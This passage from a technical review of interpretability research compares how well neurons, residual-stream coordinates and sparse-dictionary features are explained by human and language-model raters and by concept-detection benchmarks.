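They use ten random rotations $Q$, and partial versions $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any rotation turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of that angle. They also use gradient descent to search for the rotation $Q^*$ that maximizes the score, which gives an estimate of the highest score any rotation can reach.

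The comparison between models matched a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to each of the others on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The gap of 0.021 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, about 8% of the native score, but it was positive in all 12 pairs. One pair was two Pythia models with the same architecture and different seeds. Its native score was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by a similar amount, so the gap doesn't depend on a shared architecture.

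Brain recordings gave a similar result. Nine people had read the same sentences in two experiments while a scanner recorded activity in their language areas. Full rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and the correlation fell for every model.

The linguistic features are the most relevant targets here because they test whether the coordinates correspond to properties people can name. Some are yes-or-no labels, such as whether an invented word has a correct ending or whether a sentence is grammatical. The others are people's ratings of words, such as how strongly a word relates to sight or how pleasant its meaning is.

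| Linguistic feature | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Score after optimal rotation | Score after one rotation shared by all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Grammaticality (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 | 0.782 |
| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
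| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The effect also appears across layers. De Varda and colleagues checked all eight targets at four depths, and the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28.

### How far the native axes fall short

The native axes scored far below the optimal rotation for other models and for linguistic features, but the shortfall was smaller for the brain data. The headline figures use only the most reliable fifth of the language-area voxels. With all of these voxels included, the average correlations in the two experiments were 0.037 and 0.036 for random axes, 0.044 and 0.047 for native axes, and 0.057 and 0.067 for optimal axes, which puts the native axes about a third of the way from random to optimal.

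The ceiling needs careful interpretation because the optimal rotation is fitted to the target. For a single yes-or-no label, only one axis of the rotated space matters, and any direction can be an axis of some rotation, so finding the best rotation is the same as fitting a linear probe. A score of 0.778 on grammaticality means, unsurprisingly, that the residual stream contains a direction that tracks grammaticality well.

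One shared rotation does as well on all 16 tasks as 16 separate ones. It has plenty of room to do so, since the tasks have only 23 target columns between them and even the narrowest of these models has 768 axes. We can conclude that most of the information about these features lies in directions that mix many residual coordinates, so there is a lot for a dictionary to find. But the result doesn't imply that some rotation would make the remaining axes meaningful, and it doesn't measure what a dictionary would add, since an SAE trains without labels.

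The native axes do concentrate this information somewhat. De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes for the same features and measured the kurtosis of the probe weights, which is high when a few coordinates carry most of the weight. They first rescaled every coordinate to the same variance so that none would stand out by its size alone. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on randomly rotated ones, for both the labels and the ratings. A probe limited to a few coordinates should therefore do somewhat better on the native residual stream than on a rotated one. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentration reduces interference between features, but they didn't test this.

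### Growth during training

If the architecture were responsible for the gap, it should be there before training. De Varda and colleagues measured the gap in pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and 29 training checkpoints. At the start the gap averaged 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.018), and it had grown at every model size. Most of the growth came after roughly 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint.

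In all but the smallest model size, the overall match between models peaked very early, after about a billion tokens, then dropped and only partly recovered. The gap followed a different course, so it isn't just a by-product of two models becoming more alike.

Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason for individual units to converge when networks solve the same hard task. De Varda and colleagues point out that it relies on element-wise nonlinearities, so it covers only MLP neurons and does not explain why separate training runs would arrive at similar residual coordinates. They suggest that residual coordinates might inherit their responses from neurons. Adam scales the update of each down-projection weight separately, and each of these weights connects one neuron to one residual coordinate. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, and similar neurons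 recur across models, the coordinate will recur too.

I would expect this to leave visible traces in the weights, but they haven't looked for them. 

It is also possible that Adam causes the outliers and something else causes the recurring responses. Caples and Neuhaus measured only kurtosis in their model trained without Adam, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

### Limits of the matching test

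De Varda and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each sentence or single word. An explanation of a neuron or dictionary feature usually concerns the particular tokens on which it fires. Averaging over a sentence hides a coordinate's sharp response to one word in twenty, so the test could miss some of what makes an axis interpretable.

They also left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and including them inflated the results. A very large entry could do this because a rotation spreads it from one native coordinate to all the rotated ones, where it can mask their other responses. In the earlier example, a single entry of 20 among 1,279 ordinary ones makes up 24% of the vector's squared length. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer to ordinary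 coordinates, but the gaps of 0.02 to 0.05 probably omit much of the outlier effect that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured.

Finally, a privileged axis needn't be monosemantic. A coordinate could respond to five unrelated things and still track one of them better than a random direction does. De Varda and colleagues tested only for that advantage, and no one checked what else the best-matching coordinates respond to.

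### What "non-privileged" can mean for the residual stream

The architecture does not privilege the residual stream's axes. One can rotate a trained model, or train it with rotations built in, with almost no loss in performance. In models trained with Adam, however, the activations do privilege these axes. Some coordinates have enormous values, and coordinates in general respond to text in ways that recur across models slightly more than expected by chance.

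As a baseline, a residual coordinate seems to be slightly better than a random direction, so $A_{\text{residual}}$ is probably slightly above zero. This makes the predicted contrast slightly smaller than the pure rotation argument implies. In most experiments, though, residual coordinates and random directions should give similar scores.

How much the exceptions matter depends on how a study picks its units. With 20 to 60 outliers among 1,280 coordinates, a random sample of 100 would include about two to five. Keeping the largest activations on each token would select the outliers repeatedly, so they would dominate the residual baseline. A benchmark that searches for the best coordinate for each concept also scores the native axes higher than random sampling does, because only a few coordinates need to be good.

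Rotation tests give less support to the other half of the prediction, that neurons are clearly better than random directions. The vision results support it, and de Varda and colleagues note that native axes in vision networks come much closer to the optimum than those in language models. But they didn't rotate the MLP hidden layers of their 12 models. An 80% fall in the number of detected concepts and an 8% fall in average correlation are on different scales, so their difference doesn't estimate $A_{\text{hidden}} - A_{\text{residual}}$. The evidence for neurons in language models has to come from scoring their interpretability directly.

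## Interpretability ratings by people and by language models

A common measure of a unit's interpretability is how well a short description fits its activations, as judged by a person or a language model. With these ratings, the gain $G$ defined above is the difference between the average for dictionary features and the average for native axes from the same location. Many published comparisons are less direct because the dictionary comes from one location and the baseline from another.

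### From activations to a score

A human rater reads passages in which the unit is active, guesses what they have in common and grades the guess. The rubric of Bricken and colleagues has a maximum of 14 points. The rater gives up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fit it, up to 3 for how well it fits the next tokens that the unit makes more likely, and up to 3 for how specific it is. (If some of those next tokens don't fit, the rater can give back 1 point when their effects are clearly weaker than those of the tokens that do.)

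People can't do this for millions of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4. It first read passages along with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. Then, with only the explanation to go on, it predicted the neuron's activations on a piece of text, a step known as simulation. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

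$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}} .$$

Suppose a unit fires on one token in a ten-token passage. An explanation scores 1 if it leads the simulator to pick only that token, 0.67 if the simulator picks that token and one wrong one, and −0.11 if the simulator picks only one wrong token.

OpenAI announced the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and released explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. The scores were generally low and fell with depth, according to a summary in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. They were higher on a mixture of the neuron's top passages and random ones. This "top-and-random" mixture became common because random text alone rarely contains a strong activation of a rare unit. It also makes the task easier, since the simulator can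 do well by distinguishing very strong activations from very weak ones.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that take less compute and treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In *detection*, a language model uses the explanation to predict which passages activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 in both. To check the scores, they had people rate how well 81 explanations fit a total of 700 passages on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

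Different tests can give very different scores for the same feature. For example, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, since recognizing a marked URL is easy, but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting which parts of the URL the feature fires on. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the right kind of token but was too vague about the context. Scores from different methods are therefore not interchangeable, and comparing two locations requires using the same method at both.

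The choice of passages used to generate explanations also affects their scores. Paulo and colleagues generated explanations from a feature's top activations only or from every tenth of its activation range, and tested both kinds on the whole range. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations based on top activations and 0.77 for those based on the whole range. Explanations based on top activations were more specific but missed many weaker activations.

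Both detection and fuzzing need passages on which the unit is inactive. If a unit is almost never exactly zero, a researcher must first decide which of its activations to ignore, and this decision is part of the baseline.

### Neurons and features from one hidden layer

Bricken and colleagues made the cleanest comparison in the hidden layer, because their dictionary features and neurons describe the same vectors. Their one-layer model has 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 features. They excluded 168 features that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, which left 89% of the features.

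Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on top activations, the team divided each unit's range from zero to its maximum into 11 equal intervals and scored intervals separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median for feature intervals was 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. (The blinding may have been imperfect, since a unit that fires on few tokens probably looks like a dictionary feature.)

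One feature in this dictionary responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The neuron that correlates best with it, at only 0.18, fires on base64 but also on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. Neel Nanda replicated the main result on another one-layer model and reported in a comment on the paper that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the decoder directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons, although the neuron axes were still special, judging by kurtosis.

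Automated ratings agreed with the human ones. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 passages of nine tokens, half of them chosen from across the activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to predict which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

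These numbers also limit how large the contrast with the residual stream could be. The median neuron already has the lowest possible human rating, so the median residual coordinate cannot be rated lower. In the next-token test, neurons scored 8 points above chance, so replacing them with meaningless units would raise the dictionary's 16-point gain by only about 8 points. If neurons in larger models were as hard to interpret, a substantial contrast would require better dictionary features in the residual stream, which the rotation argument does not predict.

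However, a one-layer model may be a poor guide to larger ones. Its neurons must process raw tokens and word fragments, and the clearest monosemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were in the middle layers of deeper models. The ratings also don't measure what the dictionary fails to capture. Replacing the hidden layer with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the model's loss, whereas the neurons account for all of it by definition.

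### Residual stream features against four baselines

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran the corresponding test in the residual stream of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The stream is 512 wide, and their main dictionaries had twice as many features. They scored 150 units of each of five kinds:

- dictionary features
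- residual coordinates
- random directions
- directions from principal component analysis
- directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution, from independent component analysis (ICA)

GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit from 5 of the 20 passages with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then simulated the unit's activations on 5 other highly activating passages and 5 random ones, each 64 tokens long. Residual coordinates and random directions can take negative values, so Cunningham and colleagues set those to zero and rated only the positive side.

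In the early layers, dictionary features scored far above all four baselines, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 (the layers are numbered 0 to 5), ICA was about as good, and in the last layer the dictionary offered minimal improvement. Because the gain in the residual stream can range from large to close to zero within one small model, comparisons between locations at different depths are hard to interpret.

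Individual features also vary a lot around the averages. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, under an arbitrary ordering, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation for the feature with the negative score was "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit much of English.

The native axes did no better than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts for $A_{\text{residual}}$. This result is also compatible with the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured, since an effect of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 150 units with such variable scores.

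Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature that fires almost only on apostrophes, then looked for the residual stream coordinate that best represents an apostrophe in the same sentence. The most extreme coordinates were mostly the kind of outliers discussed earlier. The best candidate among the rest had many apostrophes among its strongest activations, but apostrophes explained very little of its middle and lower activations.

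Several controls make it unlikely that the dictionary's advantage comes from an unfair test. Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the number of units doesn't explain the advantage. Scoring on random passages alone lowered all scores, but the features stayed ahead, particularly in the early layers. A dictionary feature fires only when its input passes a threshold, whereas a direction from ICA or principal component analysis is active on half of the space. Cunningham and colleagues limited these baselines to as many active directions per token as the dictionary had, which closed only a small part of the gap. They did not report the same control for residual coordinates, which would have most closely tested the dictionary's gain over them.

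The ICA result suggests that part of this gain over residual coordinates comes from choosing better axes, which doesn't depend on superposition, and only the rest from having more features than dimensions. ICA learns no more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't separate an overcomplete set of features. It was still the best of the four baselines, even though it had less training data than the SAEs. In layer 4, ICA matched the dictionary, so the average rating there provides no evidence that the extra features helped.

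### The same method inside the MLP

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues apply their method to the MLPs of the same model. They probably used the hidden layer, since they compare features with "neurons", attribute training problems to the nonlinearity and refer elsewhere to "the intermediate layers of the MLP". If so, their experiments cover all four combinations needed for a full test, with features and raw neurons each examined in both the MLP hidden layer and the residual stream.

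| | Residual stream | MLP, probably hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.00086 | 0.00032 |
| Dead features | few until the dictionary is over 4 times as wide as the stream | many, except in early layers |
| Native axes | no better than random directions | neurons |
| Features compared with native axes | far better in early layers, little better in the last | many features better than neurons |

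Cunningham and colleagues give the average scores only as charts and describe the MLP results as a "mixed success". Features score higher than native axes in at least some layers, for both the MLP hidden layers and the residual stream. These results aren't enough to tell where the gain is larger, partly because the two dictionaries differ in so many ways.

The most serious difference is the number of dead features, which never fire. In an MLP dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to rate. Many features died even without a sparsity penalty. Cunningham and colleagues think the nonlinearity leaves much of the space unused, so a feature can easily get stuck where no activation reaches it. They kept more features alive by giving the encoder and decoder separate weights.

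This didn't necessarily lower the average rating of the surviving features, since small residual stream dictionaries scored as well as large ones and the average excludes dead features. But a dictionary that covers less of the layer is a worse replacement for the neurons, even if each surviving feature is easy to explain. The comparison therefore favours the residual stream in coverage, and possibly in ratings too.

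The problem came at least partly from training. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to directions that the dictionary reconstructed poorly, and only 4% of the features in their main hidden-layer dictionary were dead at the end. But their model had only one layer, and Cunningham and colleagues had less trouble in early layers anyway. The "mixed success" of 2023 is weak evidence that dictionaries suit the residual stream better, because it may only reflect how difficult it was to train dictionaries on the hidden layer at the time.

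### Thinned neurons in Gemma and Llama

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries with neurons in two much larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make neurons sparse enough for detection and fuzzing, they counted only the strongest 32 or 256 neurons on each token as active. This deals with one of the main confounds, since their SAEs had fewer than 60 active features per token. The explanations came from Llama 3.1 70B, which read 40 passages per unit. The median scores were:

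| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit with a random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Untrained SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, strongest 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, strongest 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, residual stream SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, strongest 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama, strongest 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, MLP output SAE | 0.79 | 0.79 |
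| Llama, residual stream SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The dictionaries score clearly higher than the neurons. Reducing the neurons from 256 to 32 helped slightly in Gemma and hardly at all in Llama, so density doesn't explain most of the gap. Dictionary size has a modest effect. A Gemma SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.03 to 0.04 below the one in the table, which has 131,000.

None of the SAEs reconstructs the hidden layer, since the one labelled "MLP" reconstructs the MLP output. Paulo and colleagues describe the baseline only as the neurons of the same model. If these are hidden-layer neurons, as the word usually implies, each dictionary is compared with axes from a different location. The table then contains a value for $B_{\text{hidden}}$ but none for $D_{\text{hidden}}$ or $B_{\text{residual}}$, so the contrast can't be calculated.

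The untrained SAE is still a useful comparison because it resembles a sparse version of the random baseline: its features are random directions, and only the strongest fire on each token. Paulo and colleagues appear to have used it on Gemma's residual stream. If random directions in the hidden layer would score about the same as this SAE, Gemma's neurons beat them by 0.07 on fuzzing and 0.05 on detection, while the Gemma dictionary beats them by 0.21 and 0.20. For Llama, the neurons score no better than the untrained SAE.

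By these measurements, $A_{\text{hidden}}$ would be between zero and 0.07. In the theory, this quantity produces the contrast, so the predicted contrast would be at most about a third of what a dictionary adds over random directions. This estimate assumes that the neurons are from the hidden layer and that random directions behave alike there and in the residual stream. It agrees with the ratings of the one-layer model, where the neurons' ratings also could not have been much lower.

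Llama is the only model here with dictionaries for two locations. Its residual stream SAE scored 0.02 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection than its MLP output SAE. These differences are small compared with the spread within each dictionary. On fuzzing, for example, the middle half of the residual stream SAE's features scored between 0.71 and 0.86. If hidden-layer dictionaries did about as well as MLP output dictionaries, the difference between hidden-layer and residual stream dictionaries would also be small.

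### Residual stream features against MLP neurons in Claude

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They compared 100 random features, from a dictionary of about a million, with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations and used them to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Opus also graded how specifically each explanation fit the activating text, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the features scored higher than neurons in the previous layer. The researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and got the same impression, since the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

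They had a good reason to choose this baseline. Every earlier MLP writes into the residual stream, so the stream's dictionary features might have been copies of earlier neurons, and training a dictionary would then have wasted compute. They tested this by correlating the features with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower, which corresponds to at most 9% of the variance. When they looked at the text, even the best-matching neurons had almost nothing in common with the features.

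The comparison shows that residual stream features are better units than the neurons available earlier in the model. It does not measure the gain over residual coordinates. In the notation above, the measured difference is

$$D_{\text{residual}} - B_{\text{hidden}} = G(\text{residual}) - \big(B_{\text{hidden}} - B_{\text{residual}}\big).$$

If neurons are easier to interpret than residual coordinates, the comparison understates the gain in the residual stream. If the two are equally easy to interpret, the comparison gives the gain exactly. The difference in interpretability between neurons and residual coordinates is the point in dispute, so we can't calculate the contrast by assuming a value for it.

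Templeton and colleagues found that no residual stream coordinate's activations correlated strongly with those of the features, so the dictionary didn't merely recover native axes. They didn't rate the coordinates for interpretability, though, and a coordinate could be interpretable without matching any feature in the dictionary.

The two samples also differ in depth. The features describe everything the model has computed by the middle layer, while a neuron describes one step of an earlier computation. A feature might be easier to explain because it represents a finished result. A comparison with dictionary features from the hidden layer of the preceding MLP would separate this effect from the advantage of using a dictionary.

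### Transcoders against SAEs on the MLP output

The small advantage of the residual stream SAE in Llama might suggest that MLPs are a slightly worse place for dictionaries. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give a reason to doubt this. They compared SAEs on the MLP output with transcoders and with skip transcoders, which add a linear function of the input to the prediction:

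$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The extra term models any roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features don't need to represent it. Both kinds of dictionary had the same number of features and the same number active on each token (32 in the results below). Detection and fuzzing scores are percentages averaged over 500 features, and simulation scores are averaged over 50.

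| Model | Fuzzing: SAE / skip transcoder | Detection: SAE / skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE / skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

Skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs in every model and on every test. They also disturbed the model less when they replaced its MLP. In Gemma, for example, the loss rose by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. In the smaller Pythia model, an ordinary transcoder, which has no skip term, scored nearly as high, with 85.4 on fuzzing and 78.7 on detection. This suggests that skip transcoders don't score well mainly by moving the difficult part of the computation into the skip term's matrix, which the ratings don't cover.

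Explanations of transcoder features also remained more accurate on weak activations, which suggests that these features are more monosemantic, not just easier to describe from their top examples.

Changing the type of dictionary raised the score by more than changing the location did in Llama. Moving from an SAE on the MLP output to a skip transcoder added 4 to 12 points on fuzzing and detection, while moving from the MLP output to the residual stream added 2 to 4. The two comparisons used different models, so these gains can't be added together. But a study that represents the MLP with an SAE on its output may underestimate how interpretable an MLP dictionary can be, which would make the residual stream look better than it should.

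The experiment has no neuron or residual coordinate baseline, so it provides some evidence about $D$ but no direct evidence about $G$ at either location. It also doesn't score residual stream SAEs, even though Paulo and colleagues recommend considering transcoders instead of these SAEs when training dictionaries for several layers. They base this recommendation on efficiency, since SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features, while those on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones.

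### How later findings qualify the scores

The ratings from 2023 and 2024 depended on how well models could write explanations at the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that scores rose when a larger model wrote the explanation or when GPT-4 revised it after looking for counterexamples. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart. This improved on explanations written in one attempt, both for Gemma 2 models and for MLP neurons in transformers with sparse weights. A low score for a neuron may therefore partly reflect a poor explanation. If polysemantic units benefit most from a second attempt, older studies overstate how much dictionaries improve interpretability, but nobody seems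 to have measured that benefit separately for features and neurons.

A high score can also be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. They checked whether each neuron fires on all text that refers to the stated concept and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent. They used a structured language instead, and the resulting descriptions were equally accurate and more concise.

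Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by when they fire. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The contexts in which it fires have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To rate such features, they amplified each one while the model was writing and measured how much the resulting text helped another model predict the explanation. Features that scored low on fuzzing did slightly better on this test, on average, than those that scored high. Late layers prepare the model's output, so features of this kind could explain part of the decline with depth that Cunningham and colleagues saw, as they suggested. The gain in their last layer may be larger than the ratings indicate.

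As mentioned earlier, neurons and transcoder features are nearly on par at their strongest activations. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also get high scores, so a good rating doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. In the automated scoring by Ye and colleagues, feed-forward units score close to SAE features. This is hard to reconcile with the median neuron score of 0 out of 14 in the one-layer model, unless the difference comes from the model having only one layer, the inclusion of weaker activations in its ratings, or the location of the units.

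## Benchmarks of concept detection and editing

Concept benchmarks start with a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the country a city is in, and identify the units that track it, whereas ratings start with a unit and assess how well a description fits it. Some benchmarks also edit the units they find to see whether the model's answers change accordingly. For every method, researchers search all the units for the best ones, so the results depend heavily on how many units the method has and how many it may use at once.

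### How the tasks work

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put together eight metrics for SAEs. One of them is sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues had used on MLP neurons. For each unit $j$, it compares the average activation $h_j$ on texts with the concept ($X_+$) and without it ($X_-$):

$$s_j = \left|\,\overline{h_j}(X_+) - \overline{h_j}(X_-)\,\right| .$$

A simple classifier takes only the $k$ units with the largest $s_j$ as inputs, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. Usually $k$ is 1, 2 or 5. Since $s_j$ is not divided by how much the unit varies, a unit with very large values can be selected even if it is a poor detector. This would probably happen with the outlier coordinates of the residual stream.

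Sparsity encourages a failure called absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by having a "pig" feature and a "mammal, except pigs" feature. Using the second feature to detect mammals would miss the pigs. The benchmark tests for absorption with first letters. It measures how often the main features for "starts with S" fail to fire on a word that starts with S while another feature compensates, so lower scores are better.

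The spurious correlation removal benchmark starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. It sets the units most responsible for the gender signal to zero, then measures how much of the lost accuracy in predicting profession the classifier recovers.

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests editing. Suppose we want the model to place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. We run the model on a prompt about Paris and on one about Tokyo, then use a learned mask to select which units' values to copy from the Tokyo run to the Paris run. The *cause* score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the *isolation* score is how often the other attributes stay the same. Neither score is very informative by itself, since an edit that does nothing has perfect isolation and a cause score of zero.

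### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Since an MLP already has the form of a transcoder, Ye and colleagues ran neurons through the SAEBench metrics as if they were dictionary features. They tested all layers of five models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They tried three versions of the neurons:

- plain neurons
- top-k neurons, which keep the 10 activations with the largest absolute values on each token
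- normalized neurons, which rescale each written vector to length 1 and multiply the activation by the original length, so that a weakly active neuron with a long vector isn't underrated

The dictionaries were existing SAEs for the MLP output and, where available, transcoders. Ye and colleagues also scored neurons in a transformer with random weights. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with five units per concept in sparse probing:

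| Metric | SAE on MLP output | Transcoder | Neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
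| RAVEL cause | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Normalization made little difference. In layer 16 of Llama, sparse probing scores were even closer, at 0.879 for the SAE, 0.876 for neurons and 0.837 for the random transformer. Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only limited advantages over neurons.

The random transformer makes this conclusion less clear for Gemma. Its neurons score 0.798 on sparse probing, perhaps because random weights still preserve information about which words are in the text, and many labels are easy to guess from words. Compared with that baseline, the SAE scores 0.048 higher, the transcoder 0.056 higher and the trained model's neurons 0.029 higher. The trained neurons' gain is therefore between half and two thirds of the dictionaries' gains in Gemma, and over 90% of the SAE's gain in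 Llama. Both fractions are imprecise because the probing averages have error ranges of roughly ±0.1 to ±0.16, mostly wider than the gaps between methods, although part of this spread comes from some datasets being harder for every method.

Top-k neurons have a similar problem. Keeping 10 neurons raises the automated interpretability score from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the SAE's 0.782, but lowers the sparse probing score from 0.827 to 0.768, below the random transformer's. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied $k$. Neurons can come close to the dictionaries on either measure, but in this layer they need a different setting for each. The transcoder does well on both with about 89 features active per token.

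The automated scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Ye and colleagues describe test sets of 14 passages, exactly two of which activate the unit. A judge who always answered "inactive" would get 12 of 14 right, or 0.857, which is higher than any average in the table. Comparing a score with the random transformer's is therefore probably more informative than comparing it with 0.5.

Some of the other metrics say little about which units are better:

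- **Absorption:** Neurons look best, but the random transformer also scores close to zero. A low score therefore doesn't require units that represent letters well.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** Dictionaries have their largest relative lead here, but the SAE's average is 0.170 ± 0.191, and scores range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units are removed. Ye and colleagues treat this metric with caution.
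- **RAVEL:** All cause scores are about 0.01 or lower, so the edits almost never worked, and high isolation is what one would expect from edits that do almost nothing. Ye and colleagues give RAVEL more weight because its results are stable, but scores near zero have little room to vary. A likely reason for the failures is that one MLP adds only a small part of what the residual stream contains about a city.

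The comparison also mixes locations, since these SAEs reconstruct the MLP output rather than the hidden layer. Transcoders are a fairer comparison for neurons. In Gemma's MLP, they score 0.027 higher than neurons on sparse probing and 0.080 higher on automated interpretability. The automated interpretability gap shrinks to 0.018 if the top-k rule is applied to neurons. Computing the contrast $\Delta$ would require the same metrics for a residual stream SAE and for residual coordinates.

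A wider hidden layer doesn't seem to make neurons better units of analysis. Across seven Pythia models with 2,048 to 20,480 neurons per layer, the automated interpretability score declined gradually from 0.727 to 0.693, and sparse probing ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 with no clear trend. These models differ in more than width, but the results give little reason to think that adding neurons would be enough to match a dictionary.

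### Human judgement and overlap with a transcoder

One of the researchers also classified 50 units of each kind from the same layer of Gemma, without knowing which kind each was, by reading the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly. The researcher called a unit "superficial" if it fired on, for example, a particular word or digits, and "conceptual" if it responded to a broader idea such as coasts or recipes.

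| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

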